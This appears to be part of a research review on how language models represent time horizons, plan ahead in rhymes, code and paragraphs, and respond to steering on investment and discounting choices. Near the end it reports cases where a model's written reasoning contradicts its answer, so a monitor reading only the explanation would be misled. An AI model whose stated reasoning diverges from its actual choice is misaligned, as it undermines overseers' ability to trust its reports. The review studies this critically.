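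Some of the 31 features respond to the form of a year, such as "years starting with 20". Govindan and colleagues also found features tied to what happened in a period, including one for language about the coronavirus pandemic. Mentions of people, places and events from the right years activated these features even when the text gave no year, while material unrelated to any period did not. If the model uses these features for recall, part of its representation of a year may consist of associations with that year's events. The inversion experiment did not test this, because it targeted the 31 features common to all years.

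### Where a horizon influences the choice

The most direct evidence for stated time horizons comes from patching experiments by Rios-Sialer and colleagues on Qwen3-4B. Using 71 pairs of investment prompts, they swapped the output of one attention layer or feed-forward block at a time and measured how much the model's preference between the short-term and long-term options changed. Attention in layer 24 had the largest effect, followed by the feed-forward blocks in layers 35 and 31 and attention in layer 21. Layer 24 was also the only attention layer with a disruption score above 0.5 when the researchers replaced its output on the intact prompt with its output from the altered prompt.

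A second method gave similar results. The researchers used gradients to estimate the effect of patching each component on questions that did not follow the investment template. The estimated effects peaked sharply at layer 24, with a smaller peak at layers 31 to 35.

They then patched 160 pairs of prompts that asked the model to classify a goal as short-term or long-term. Layer 24 again had the largest effect of any attention layer, and layer 21 had one of the largest. The investment problem depended most on feed-forward blocks near the output, whereas the classification task relied mainly on those in layers 8 to 11, with contributions from layers 18 and 27.

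The overlap could mean that layer 24 handles time horizons in both tasks, or that it carries the result of any comparison to the position where the model writes its answer. The second explanation is plausible because both tasks require the model to give one of two answers in a fixed format. Any choice that depends on earlier text must also involve some attention layer, since attention is the only way a transformer moves information between tokens.

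Rios-Sialer and colleagues acknowledge that this part of the network encodes more than temporal preference, since their probes for arithmetic errors also work there. They add that the direction for errors is at right angles to the direction for temporal preference, but this is weak evidence that the two are functionally separate, because two random directions in Qwen3-4B's hidden states would typically be 88.9° apart.

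To find out what layer 24 does, researchers could patch it on choices in the same format that don't involve time, such as which of two boxes is heavier. If the layer mattered just as much for those choices, it would probably be a general readout. If it mattered less, it would still be unclear whether it carries the length of the horizon, the words that express it or the resulting preference. Patching between equal horizons in different units would help separate the length from the words, and patching between different horizons that lead to the same choice would help separate the length from the preference.

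### Steering towards the long-term answer

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tried to shift Qwen3-4B's preferences by adding a vector derived from their probes for short-term and long-term answers. They measured the effect with a score that compares the probabilities of the two answers on a logarithmic scale. Without steering, the average score was 0.17, a slight preference for the long-term answer. Adding the vector at layer 22 with a strength of 50 raised the score to 1.39, which multiplies the odds of the long-term answer by *e*^1.22, or about 3.4. If the two answers were the only possibilities, the probability of the long-term answer would rise from about 54% to 80%.

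Steering in the opposite direction favoured short-term answers. It worked best at layers 19 to 22, although the probes were most accurate at layer 26. At a strength of 20, for example, the scores were 0.68 to 0.72 in those four layers and 0.46 to 0.56 in the later layers tested.

This difference makes sense if attention in layer 24 helps to form the choice. A vector added at layer 22 is part of the input to layer 24, while one added at layer 26 is too late to affect that step. A probe can still work after layer 24, and may even work better there, because the hidden states can then include the results of the model's own processing. Part of the difference may also arise because hidden states in later layers have larger norms, so a vector of fixed length changes them proportionally less.

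*Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* tested the larger Qwen3-32B with a simpler vector:

*v* = *h̄*(long-term) − *h̄*(short-term)

The two terms are the average hidden states over the long-term and short-term answers in the training set. The researchers scaled the vector to length 1, multiplied it by a strength between −128 and 128, and added it at the last token of the prompt and every token the model generated. The model then chose between complete short-term and long-term answers to 100 new questions with time words and 300 without. The options appeared in random order so that a preference for the first option would not look like a preference for the long term.

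The model chose more long-term answers at positive strengths and fewer at negative strengths. The effect appeared in all seven layers tested, which ranged from layer 24 to layer 48 of the model's 64, and was largest at layer 44 for both sets of questions. Vectors of the same length in a random direction at right angles to *v* had much smaller effects, and reversing their sign did not consistently reverse the change in choices.

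The strongest interventions were very large compared with the hidden states they changed. They added a vector of length 128, while the average length of the hidden state rose from 202 at layer 24 to 355 at layer 48. The vector was therefore 36% to 63% as long as the state, and adding it at right angles would turn the state by 20° to 32°. At strengths of up to 16, the vector was less than 8% as long as the state and would turn it by less than 5°. Results at these lower strengths are a better guide to how the model might behave when its hidden states stay close to those that ordinary text produces.

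### Why control over answers does not isolate time

The random-direction control rules out the possibility that any disturbance of the same size would have produced the result, but a vector for another concept, such as urgency or abstract language, might still have produced it. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to nearly every direction with a clear meaning, so a vector for one of these concepts might affect the choices much more than a random one.

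The vector also reflects the more abstract wording of the long-term answers. If it had a component of 0.6 along a direction for time horizon and 0.8 along a perpendicular direction for abstraction, steering with a strength of 50 would move the hidden state by 30 along the first and 40 along the second. Either shift could make the model choose more long-term answers, so its choices alone would not show which direction was responsible.

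The test questions for Qwen3-32B have the same problem because they resemble the training questions. If steering had made the model more likely to choose abstract answers, it would have chosen the long-term option more often in both sets. Qwen3-4B's free-form text also fits this explanation, since negative steering produced the language of triage and positive steering produced the language of strategy. The Qwen3-32B study also tested its vector on choices between sums of money at stated delays, where abstract wording is less of a concern.

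Researchers could test whether the model normally relies on the direction by removing it and checking whether changing the stated horizon still affects the model's choice. If the choice still changed, the model would have another way to use the horizon, as Gemma seems to have for dates.

For a more specific steering experiment, researchers could build separate vectors for urgency and abstraction from answers with the same time horizon, remove those components from the long-term vector, and steer with the remainder. They could also ask the steered model to state the deadline given in the prompt. If the vector moves the hidden state along a scale of time, the stated deadline should rise from one year to two, then five, as the steering strength increases. If it mainly makes strategic answers more likely, the stated deadline should remain one year while the model chooses the long-term option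 more often.

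## How far ahead do models plan their own text?

Researchers measure how far ahead a model plans in tokens, sentences, paragraphs or steps of reasoning, because look-ahead concerns the text and not the time it describes. A plan to restore a forest over a century can fit into two sentences, while a recipe for a ten-minute curry may need forty. Results range from a single word to a whole paragraph, partly because researchers disagree about what counts as planning.

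### What counts as planning

Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) define planning broadly in *Parascopes*. They count a model as planning a paragraph if researchers can decode information about the paragraph from the model's hidden states before the model writes it. They acknowledge that a complex probe might infer a plan the model doesn't have, and that a probe's failure doesn't rule out a plan.

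In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set two causal conditions for planning. In forward planning, a representation of a word causes the model to write that word at some point after the next token. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to choose earlier words that prepare for that word. They argue that decoding later text from a model's representations is not enough to show planning. If a model is writing 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could probably predict many of the later numbers, although the task needs no planning.

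The paper's example is "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. This would be forward planning. It would be backward planning only if the representation also caused the model to write "is", which is unlikely because "is" would fit any capital.

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar test to the features that a sparse autoencoder finds. A planning feature must promote a word that the model has not yet written. Suppressing the feature must change the next token, change at least one token leading up to that word, and remove the word from the output. If the feature matters only immediately before the word appears, the paper calls the process improvisation.

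### Rhymes

The best-known evidence of planning comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 study by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". According to Nainani and colleagues, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the second line, which ended in "like a starving rabbit". When Lindsey's team suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line ended in "a powerful habit" instead. The intervention changed the rhyme and the words before it, so it meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions.

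Nainani and colleagues gave a similar prompt to Gemma 2 2B, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They found no feature that passed their test. Some of the features behind "habit" respond to sounds, and others to phrases about compulsion such as "had to grab". The features that promote "habit" affected the output only at the last step, so the model seems to have found a suitable word when it needed one.

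Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared decoding with causal influence in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. The models completed 1,200 couplets whose first lines came from Claude Sonnet 4.6. Ma and Rui then used probes to predict the rhyming word from the hidden state at the line break, on average eight tokens before that word. In the largest model of each family, these probes did clearly better than probes at the first token of the second line, although that token is closer to the rhyme. But in ordinary web text and books, probes looking eight tokens ahead did no better than a guess based on word frequency.

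To find out whether the models use this information, Ma and Rui patched hidden states between pairs of prompts. In one prompt, the first line ended with "She felt a sudden sense of fright", and the other had "fear" in place of "fright". If the state at the line break determines the rhyme, inserting the "fear" state into the "fright" prompt should produce a second line that rhymes with "fear". The table shows how often the rhyme changed when they replaced the state in every layer at once.

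| Model | State replaced at the rhyme word | State replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma 3 27B relied on the line break, and none of the other 13 models exceeded 7% at that position. In Gemma 3 27B, the influence moves from the rhyme word to the line break around layer 30. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 cause most of this shift. Changing only what these heads copy from the rhyme word produced the new rhyme 57% of the time, compared with 63% when Ma and Rui replaced the whole state at the best single layer.

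The other models apparently use "fright" directly when they produce the rhyming word, although the same information is readable at the line break. This doesn't require planning. The exact rates are uncertain because the experiment used only five pairs of prompts, and the rate at Gemma's best layer varied from 40% to 90% between them. Gemma 3 27B meets the condition for forward planning, but the experiment measured only the rhyme, so it doesn't show whether the model's earlier words set up the rhyme.

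*What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, which seems to conflict with this result. The difference probably comes from how planning is defined. *What's the plan?* counts a representation of the rhyme family at the end of the first line as forward planning. Ma and Rui report that in most of that study's models, this representation stayed at the rhyme word.

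### Preparing the words before the goal

Some grammar tasks require a model to look ahead by only one word. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model must choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen3 models on 458 descriptions of professions and objects. Every model chose "a" more than 80% of the time when it was correct. Among the five models with up to 14 billion parameters, only the largest did as well with "an", and the two smallest always chose "a".

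Removing the features for the planned word made "an" less likely where it was correct. Multiplying their activation by five made it more likely in cases where the model had failed. To test whether the features for "accountant" promoted "an" directly, the researchers repeated the intervention while holding all other features fixed. The effect was much weaker, which suggests that these features act through separate features for choosing an article.

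A model can work out an upcoming word without using it to choose the words that lead up to it. When asked how many animals remained after some had left, the smaller models could calculate the answer but did not use it to choose the verb, and wrote sentences such as "there are 1 dog".

The same researchers tested couplets using 985 first lines. At the end of the first line, they suppressed the features for its rhyme sound and amplified those for another. Qwen3 14B switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, a moderate success given that it normally rhymes only about 60% of the time. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from the original and steered second lines, then had the model complete each while steering it towards the new rhyme. It produced that rhyme about equally often in both cases, so although steering had changed the words leading up to the rhyme, those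 changes did not make the new rhyme more likely.

Planning may be unusually easy to find in rhyme. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) argues that models have dedicated features for rhyme sounds because poems and nursery rhymes are common on the web. The study found no comparably distinct features for code types or cooking, so its method for locating plans could not work there. It notes that models might still plan in those areas by other means.

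### Planning in code

Nainani and colleagues applied their test to 60 Python problems that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B had solved. They classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and left 36 unclassified. One problem asks for a function that sorts pairs by their second element, which Python numbers as element 1. The model wrote "sorted(marks" and then a comma to introduce a sorting rule. When the model predicted the comma, a feature was already promoting the "1" that the model would write eight tokens later. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead and never wrote the "1".

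Another example is less convincing. The formula for the *n*th tetrahedral number is *n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/6, and the study traces the plan to write the "2" back to a first-layer feature at the word "find" in the instructions. Judging by the prompt format, that word comes before the description of what to find. A transformer passes information only forwards through the text, so the feature could not yet represent a plan to use this formula. Suppressing the feature must have changed the answer in some other way.

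A feature can also easily pass the test by accident, because it only needs to have the future token among those it promotes most. The researchers found features that passed even though the other tokens they promoted were unrelated to the task. The 13 cases are therefore better treated as candidates than as confirmed plans.

The best evidence comes from the version of Gemma without instruction tuning, which wrote an incorrect formula for the tetrahedral problem. It had features promoting both "2" and a minus sign, and suppressing the minus-sign features made it write the correct formula. Random damage would be much less likely to repair a wrong answer than to break a correct one.

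### What a paragraph break contains

Pochinkov and colleagues looked for longer plans, covering the whole next paragraph. They saved Llama 3.2 3B's hidden states at the blank line it writes between paragraphs, then inserted them into an otherwise empty prompt to see what the model would write. They also trained a linear map from the hidden states to an embedding of the next paragraph, which another model turned back into text. The table shows how similar the texts from both methods were to the paragraph the model had originally written.

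| What the method had access to | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| An empty prompt | 0.20 |
| The saved states in an empty prompt | 0.43 |
| The first five tokens of the paragraph | 0.50 |
| The saved states, through the linear map | 0.55 |
| All the preceding text | 0.82 |

The hidden states at the break are therefore about as informative as the first five tokens of the next paragraph. They mostly contain that paragraph's general subject. The linear map produced text in a related field or closer 76% of the time, but its text shared details with some supporting facts only 3% of the time. Inserting the states into an empty prompt matched details more often (15%) and the subject less often (43%).

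Predicting the outline of an entire response from the model's internal state at its start was harder. The decoded outlines matched the response's subject at least moderately in 54% of cases, but matched its details even minimally in only 24%. The next paragraph's subject also appeared late. In Gemma 2 9B, text decoded from tokens before the paragraph break had an average similarity of 0.12 to the next paragraph, compared with 0.48 for text decoded at the break. Both results suggest that small models prepare the next paragraph only when they are about to start it.

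### When the prompt already predicts the text

In another experiment, Pochinkov and colleagues asked a model for one paragraph about cleaning a house, then one about either monster trucks or a kidney disease. The hidden state at the break between the paragraphs contained the second subject. But the prompt had already named that subject, so the model may have planned the paragraph or may only have looked up what the user wanted next.

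The same problem affects any study that decodes future text. A request for a curry recipe makes onions likely, so a probe that detects the request will predict onions whether or not the model has planned to mention them. To test for planning, researchers need to compare the probe's predictions with predictions made from the prompt alone. Baselines that use an empty prompt or five tokens of the next paragraph don't provide that comparison.

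*What is temporal awareness?*, the introduction to a project on how models represent time horizons, describes a code-writing test. A simple predictor that used only the function's name and inputs did as well as a probe of the model's hidden states. For example, if a function is called "count_vowels" and takes a piece of text, most programmers could guess that it will contain a loop and return a whole number. The introduction doesn't name the model or give the scores, so the result is more useful as a warning about probes than as a measurement. The project now compares every probe with a series of simple baselines.

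Hanna and Ameisen found a similar weakness in an experiment by Dong and colleagues (2025). The models read the first sentence of a story and had to continue it with a sentence that introduced a new animal. A probe at the last token of the prompt could often predict which of four common animals Llama 3 8B would choose. Hanna and Ameisen then replaced the hidden states at that token, in every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to another animal. In every model they tested, the other animal appeared less than 10% of the time, and the original animal remained more than 70% of the time.

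The probe may have detected the setting of the story, which makes some animals more likely than others. A plan spread over several tokens would also have survived the intervention, because the model could still read the rest of the original prompt. But the new sentences showed little sign of preparation for a particular animal. In one, a "small, curious fox" entered a garage, a description that would fit many other animals.

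Hidden states can also contain information about later text even if the model computed that information for another purpose. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) distinguish "pre-caching", in which a model computes something now because it will be useful later, from "breadcrumbs", in which information needed for the current token happens to help with later ones. A probe that outperformed every text-only baseline could still be detecting breadcrumbs.

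### The horizon depends on the task

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, avoid training a probe to predict future text. They use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

*I*(*A*; *B*) = Σ *p*(*a*, *b*) log [*p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*b*))]

The sum runs over all pairs of values. Suppose *A* and *B* each have two equally common values. With base-2 logarithms, the mutual information is 1 bit if they always match, 0.53 bits if they match 90% of the time, and 0 if they match half the time.

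Hidden states have too many dimensions for this calculation, so the researchers first trained a network to assign each set of states to one of a limited number of codes. *A* is the code for the hidden states at all the prompt's tokens, in every layer but the last. *B* is the code for the last-layer state from which the model predicts a particular later token. The amount of information depends on the number of codes and how much detail they discard, so the researchers divided each value by the largest in the same experiment and compared only the pattern across tokens.

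The researchers trained small models with the GPT-3 Small architecture on separate tasks. When the model continued sentences from an artificial grammar, the shared information fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. In the other main task, the prompt listed the connections in a network, and the model had to write a path between two fixed points. The shared information stayed high along the path, and on short paths it was higher for the second intermediate point than for the first. They suggest that the model works backwards from the goal, as a person might.

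Part of this difference may come from the prompts. A list of connections allows only a few correct paths, whereas a partial sentence can end in many ways. The code for the prompt's hidden states could therefore share more information with later steps on the path task, even if the model had not started solving the problem.

Each problem had two correct paths and an incorrect decoy, with no intermediate points in common. In models trained in the usual way, the prompt's code shared 7.6 times as much information with the unchosen correct path as with the decoy. On longer paths, the ratio fell to 1.45. A code that only recorded the connections would not obviously share more information with a correct path than with the decoy, so the models had probably done some of the work of finding a path before writing their answers.

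Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, found a much shorter horizon in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They studied Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that they trained on their 12 tasks. They trained probes at each token of the reasoning to predict the final answer, the next eight tokens and the reasoning's total length.

One task was to decide whether a digit appears an odd or even number of times in a sequence. The prompt contains the whole sequence, so the answer is fixed from the start, but the model has to calculate it. The probe could read the answer only when the calculation was essentially complete. In the specially trained model, it scored 0.51 when the model had counted all but the last digit, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, and 0.97 after the last digit. For Qwen3-32B, the score rose from 0.51 to 0.94 between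 the same two points.

Probes could detect the likely answers to general knowledge questions much earlier. But these early predictions were less accurate than the answers Qwen3-32B gave when it skipped the reasoning, so they seem to reflect an initial guess rather than the result of planned reasoning. Probes could predict the reasoning text only a short way ahead. In the specially trained model, the probe's top five guesses included the correct token more than half the time for the next two tokens, but accuracy declined for later tokens. Accuracy stayed high further ahead on tasks with repetitive reasoning, such as counting digits.

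These results are good evidence that models don't represent the exact answer to a multi-step problem far in advance, but weaker evidence that they lack a general plan. Someone who intends to count the digits one by one and then check the total has a complete plan but doesn't yet know the answer. A better way to look for such a plan would be to probe for the method on problems that a model could solve in several ways.

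### Is there a variable for the length of a plan?

A model could represent part of a plan's content, such as a rhyme, a paragraph's subject or the next point on a path, without representing how long the plan is. A variable for length would have similar values for a five-step recipe and a five-step repair, and a different value for a ten-step recipe.

In the most direct test, Xu and colleagues trained probes to predict the total length of a model's reasoning. At the start of the reasoning, the probes were unreliable on most tasks. They did well when the model had to count digits or find the largest sum in a list of numbers, but both tasks require longer reasoning for longer inputs, so the probes could have relied on input length. They did poorly when the model had to decide whether two points in a network were connected, where the length of the reasoning depends on the path between the points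 and not on the size of the input.

Hanna and Ameisen found features in Qwen3 models that come closer to signaling remaining length. These features are most active two to four tokens before the end of a line, whatever the line is about. Amplifying them early in the second line of a couplet made all but the smallest model reach a rhyme more than two tokens sooner than usual. But the models sometimes kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray", so the features may indicate that a rhyme is due rather than how many tokens remain.

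The mechanisms for breaking lines at a fixed width and counting down to a target length are better examples of internal scales for text, but in those experiments the prompt stated the length or gave examples of it. None of these studies identifies a variable for the length of a plan the model formed itself.

To look for an internal signal of plan length, researchers could ask a model for the same plan many times and let it choose the number of steps. The hidden states at the end of the prompt would be identical in every run, so they could not explain why some plans had three steps and others seven. The researchers would have to test whether the hidden states after the first step predict the number of steps better than the words written so far do. They could then patch the proposed signal from a seven-step plan into a three-step one. If the signal represents length, the model should write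 more steps without changing the subject of the plan.

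## Does a represented horizon guide choices and plans?

To use a time horizon, a model has to compare it with the time each option takes. An investment that pays out in ten years is no use to a family that needs its money within two, however large the return. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave 30 models choices of this kind. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the model in which they had found hidden states ordered by horizon, did no better than a model that always picks the first option listed.

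### Investments that pay out too late

Every prompt offered a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum ($100,000, $300,000 or $500,000) in ten years. The researchers combined the three larger sums with ten settings for the horizon, two orders for the options, two styles of label and eight framings of the task, which gave 960 prompts per model. At horizons of one, two and five years, only the six-month option pays out in time, so they measured coherence as the share of prompts at those horizons for which a model chose that option.

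The table shows how often four of the models chose the ten-year investment. A coherent model would never choose it at horizons of one to five years.

| Horizon | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Original Qwen3-4B | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 99% | 94% | 88% |
| 6 months | 0% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 year | 47% | 55% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 years | 50% | 82% | 0% | 1% |
| 5 years | 53% | 92% | 0% | 3% |
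| 10 years | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 years | 100% | 100% | 97% | 82% |

The figures for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 are near 50% because it almost always chose whichever investment was listed first. When the researchers swapped the order of the two options, the model chose the same investment in only 6% of pairs at one year and at five years, and in none at two years. The size of the reward and the style of the labels made little difference.

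The horizon still had some effect. Without one, the model nearly always preferred the ten-year investment. A horizon of six months made it choose the six-month investment every time, and a horizon of ten years made it choose the ten-year one. Both horizons repeat one option's delay word for word, so the model could have answered by matching phrases. Horizons between six months and ten years seem to have disrupted the model's usual preference without leading it to check which investment would pay out in time.

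This affects how to interpret the patching experiments on the same model. In a case that Rios-Sialer and colleagues examine token by token, the model chose the six-month investment when the horizon was eight months and the ten-year investment when they removed the horizon. They treat the first choice as coherent. But the prompt listed the six-month investment first, and eight months is between a horizon at which option order had no effect and one at which it determined almost every choice. The patching may therefore have traced how a stated horizon makes the model choose the first option. Repeating the case with the options swapped would show whether it did.

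### An ordered horizon that the model fails to apply

To answer correctly, a model has to represent the horizon and both delays, compare them, rule out any option that comes too late, and choose the larger remaining reward. The fan of hidden states is evidence only about how the model represents the horizon. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 may have a usable scale but fail at the comparison, or it may have only an ordered set of unit words, which would not be enough to determine that two years is too short for an investment that takes ten.

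The original Qwen3-4B chose the ten-year investment gradually more often as the horizon grew, and its coherence score was only 24%. The gradual change may mean that it was choosing the option whose delay seemed most similar to the horizon. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint between six months and ten years is √(0.5 × 10), or about 2.2 years, so a five-year horizon is closer to ten years. On a linear scale, it is slightly closer to six months. Choosing the nearest delay on a logarithmic scale would therefore produce the wrong answer at five years. It would not explain why the model was already wrong more than half the time at one year, although the shared word "years" might.

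Several commercial models (the Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and o3) scored between 95% and 100%, but no open model did. Rios-Sialer and colleagues argue that the Claude models succeed by following a simple rule, choosing the early investment whenever the horizon is under ten years. However, a model that reasoned correctly would switch at the same point in this test, because the later investment always took ten years. Better evidence comes from horizons of 20 and 50 years, where both investments pay out in time and the larger one is the obvious choice. At these horizons, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 began to choose based on the order of the options, while Claude Opus 4.7 did not. Changing the later investment's delay to four or fifteen years would separate the two explanations, since a fixed ten-year rule would then give wrong answers.

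The researchers examined hidden states only in Qwen models, and the one model whose internal arrangement is known fails the test. Several commercial models pass, but nobody has shown that they have an ordered representation of the horizon or that they use one. They might compare the written numbers as they do in arithmetic, and a reasoning model such as o3 can work through the comparison in text before it answers. A useful follow-up would be to train an open model until it passes, then check whether its hidden states for horizons and delays have changed and whether patching a longer horizon into a prompt makes it accept the later investment.

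### How steeply models discount the future

Without a deadline, both investments are possible, and the choice depends on how much value a reward loses by arriving later. Economists call this loss discounting. A common formula for people's choices is the hyperbolic one:

*V* = *A* / (1 + *kD*)

Here *A* is the amount, *D* is the delay in days, *V* is what the delayed amount is worth to the person today, and *k* is the discount rate. A higher *k* means less patience. For someone with a rate of 0.013, $100 in 100 days is worth 100 / (1 + 1.3), or about $43 today. For someone with a rate of 0.0025, it is worth 100 / (1 + 0.25), or $80.

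A standard questionnaire, which Kirby, Petry and Bickel used in 1999, estimates *k* from 27 choices between a smaller amount now and a larger one later. The estimate is the rate that agrees with the most answers. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave the questionnaire to the original Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, which they told to answer as a 35-year-old with a stable job and average finances. They also report results for a Claude and a Gemini model. For the two Qwen models, they also estimated *k* separately from each question. They kept the question's immediate amount and delay fixed and searched for the delayed amount, up to 20 times the immediate amount, at which the model changed its answer.

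| Model or group | Rate from the questionnaire | Median rate from the boundary search | Questions with a boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 0.018 | 26 of 27 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 0.057 | 8 of 27 |
| Gemini | 0.0016 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude | 0.0016 | not tested | not tested |
| People who did not use drugs | 0.013 | not tested | not tested |
| People dependent on heroin | 0.025 | not tested | not tested |

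The models are five to eight times as patient on the questionnaire as people who did not use drugs. The boundary search gives Qwen3-4B a median discount rate seven times its questionnaire rate and slightly above the human questionnaire rate. The study's main claim, that models discount the future much less steeply than people, therefore depends on the method. No people took part in the boundary search, so there is no human rate from that method for a fair comparison.

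The questionnaire may also make the models look more consistent than they are. It can produce only a limited set of rates, which is probably why three models share the value 0.0016. It is also decades old, so its questions may have been in the models' training text.

The boundary search assumes that a model chooses the immediate amount up to some point and the delayed amount beyond it, so if the answers go back and forth, the search finds only one of the points where the choice changes. A question has no boundary if the model always chooses the immediate amount or always chooses the delayed one. The researchers treat such questions as a sign of extreme impatience, but some of the 19 might reflect unlimited patience, since in one condition Qwen3-8B chose $54 in 117 days over $54 at once.

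Neither method gives the models a stable discount rate. An internal scale of delays is only one input to a choice between earlier and later payments. Even if a model placed "7 days" and "160 days" accurately on that scale, it would still need a consistent way to trade delay for money.

### What changes when models write out their reasoning

Writing out reasoning before answering raised the number of questions with a boundary from 8 to 12 for Qwen3-8B, but lowered it from 26 to 10 for Qwen3-4B, because the smaller model kept choosing the immediate amount. It preferred $31 today to $620 in a week, which implies a discount rate above (20 − 1) / 7, or 2.7, about 200 times the human rate. When the delayed amount was $85, it mentioned the risk of inflation, which could hardly matter over seven days.

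The researchers also asked the models to answer as a person in treatment for heroin addiction. In the questionnaire, this raised both models' rates by a factor of about 1.6, close to the difference between the two groups of people. With written reasoning, however, Qwen3-8B chose to wait in 22 of the 27 original questions and said that waiting would support its recovery. The role seems to have prompted advice about self-control instead of the impatience that Kirby's participants showed.

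The written reasons did not always match the answers. In one case, Qwen3-4B wrote that it would prefer $14 today and then answered "later". In another, it gave almost the same argument for taking $47 now whether the alternative was $924 or $925, but its answers differed. A monitor that read only the explanation would have misjudged the model's choice in both cases.

Other researchers have studied time preference through behaviour alone. Rios-Sialer and colleagues cite Mazyaki and colleagues' *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), which compares models with people and leaves open which formula best describes a model's discounting. They place *What Do LLMs Want?* (January 2026), by Cook and colleagues at the US Federal Reserve, among studies of economic biases that also compare models with people. Neither study examines the models' internals, so agreement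 between their results would not show that the models share an internal scale.

### Changing the price of waiting

Steering gives more direct evidence linking hidden states to choices about money. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* tested whether the vector it had built from short-term and long-term answers changed a different kind of choice. The prompts asked Qwen3-32B whether to take one amount now or another after a stated delay. They combined 12 delays, from one hour to 3,650 days, with eight ratios between the two amounts, from 1 to 100. Each combination appeared at eight scales of money, so a ratio of 2 could mean $30 versus $60 or $800 versus $1,600. This gave 768 answers at each steering strength.

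They summarised the answers with an indifference multiplier, the estimated ratio at which the model is equally willing to take the money now or wait. A multiplier of 3 means that it wants $300 later in place of $100 now. The estimate is an average on a logarithmic axis:

log *m*\* = log *m*ₘᵢₙ + Σ *w*ᵢ*q*ᵢ

Here *q*ᵢ is the share of answers in which the model took the immediate amount at ratio *i*, and *w*ᵢ is the width of the part of the axis that ratio *i* represents. If, for some delay, the model always takes the immediate amount at ratios up to 1.5 and always waits at ratios of 2 or more, the multiplier is halfway between 1.5 and 2 on the logarithmic axis, at √(1.5 × 2), or about 1.73.

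The table gives the results for steering at layer 40, averaged over the 12 delays.

| Steering | Indifference multiplier | Share of answers choosing to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Strength 128, towards the short term | 8.34 | 36.3% |
| None | 2.67 | 54.7% |
| Strength 128, towards the long term | 1.12 | 80.4% |

On average, the model required $834 later in place of $100 when steered towards the short term, and $112 when steered towards the long term. Across the seven layers, the multiplier under short-term steering was 4.6 to 14.5 times the multiplier under long-term steering. Random vectors of the same length had no such consistent effect. The ratio between their two opposite directions ranged from 0.39 to 1.69, so the direction that gave the larger multiplier varied.

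Under the hyperbolic formula, the multiplier for a delay *D* is 1 + *kD*. Over these 12 delays, the multiplier would average about 3.5 for someone with the human rate of 0.013 and about 1.6 for someone with a rate of 0.0016. Unsteered Qwen3-32B's average falls between the two, but the model may not follow this formula, and the questions differ from those in the questionnaire.

Most of the change occurred at long delays. At ten years, the multiplier was more than 56 times as high with short-term steering as with long-term steering, compared with a median ratio of 4.9 across the delays. The ten-year ratio is a lower limit because, with short-term steering, the model did not choose to wait even for 100 times the money.

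A change in discounting would produce this pattern, because 1 + *kD* hardly depends on *k* when *D* is an hour. A general bias towards the word "now" might too. A moderate bias may not change an easy choice, such as $100 now or $200 in an hour, but it could change a closer one about money in a year. Researchers could test for this bias by offering two delayed amounts, such as one in 30 days and another in 395 days, so that neither answer involves the word "now".

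The answers to the money questions are still the best evidence that the vector affects time preference, because these questions avoid the contrast between practical and strategic wording that complicates the binary answers. But a vector for caution, ambition or willingness to take risks might also change these answers, since waiting for more money involves all three. Testing the steered model on choices without a delay, such as $50 for certain or a one-in-three chance of $200, would help tell these explanations apart. The study also didn't compare steering with instructing the model to think long-term, and the figures in the table come from the largest intervention tested.

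### Long-term steering and travel plans

A model that gives more weight to the future might also plan better. The Qwen3-32B study tested this by applying its layer-40 vector to the model during TravelPlanner, a planning benchmark (Xie et al., 2024). The model had to write itineraries for 180 requests, with transport, accommodation, meals and attractions for each day. The requests covered three levels of difficulty and three trip lengths.

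Without steering, Qwen3-32B produced a plan for 96.7% of the requests, but almost none of its plans met every requirement. The researchers therefore measured the share of individual commonsense checks that the plans passed. Moderate steering towards the long term raised this share, while steering towards the short term and the strongest steering towards the long term both lowered it.

The evidence for an improvement is weak. The study describes the changes as moderate, but reports no repeated runs or margin of error for this test, and no control run with a random vector. Without that control, a moderate disturbance of another kind might also have helped, for instance by making the model write longer plans. The random vectors in the money experiment don't rule this out, because they tested a different output.

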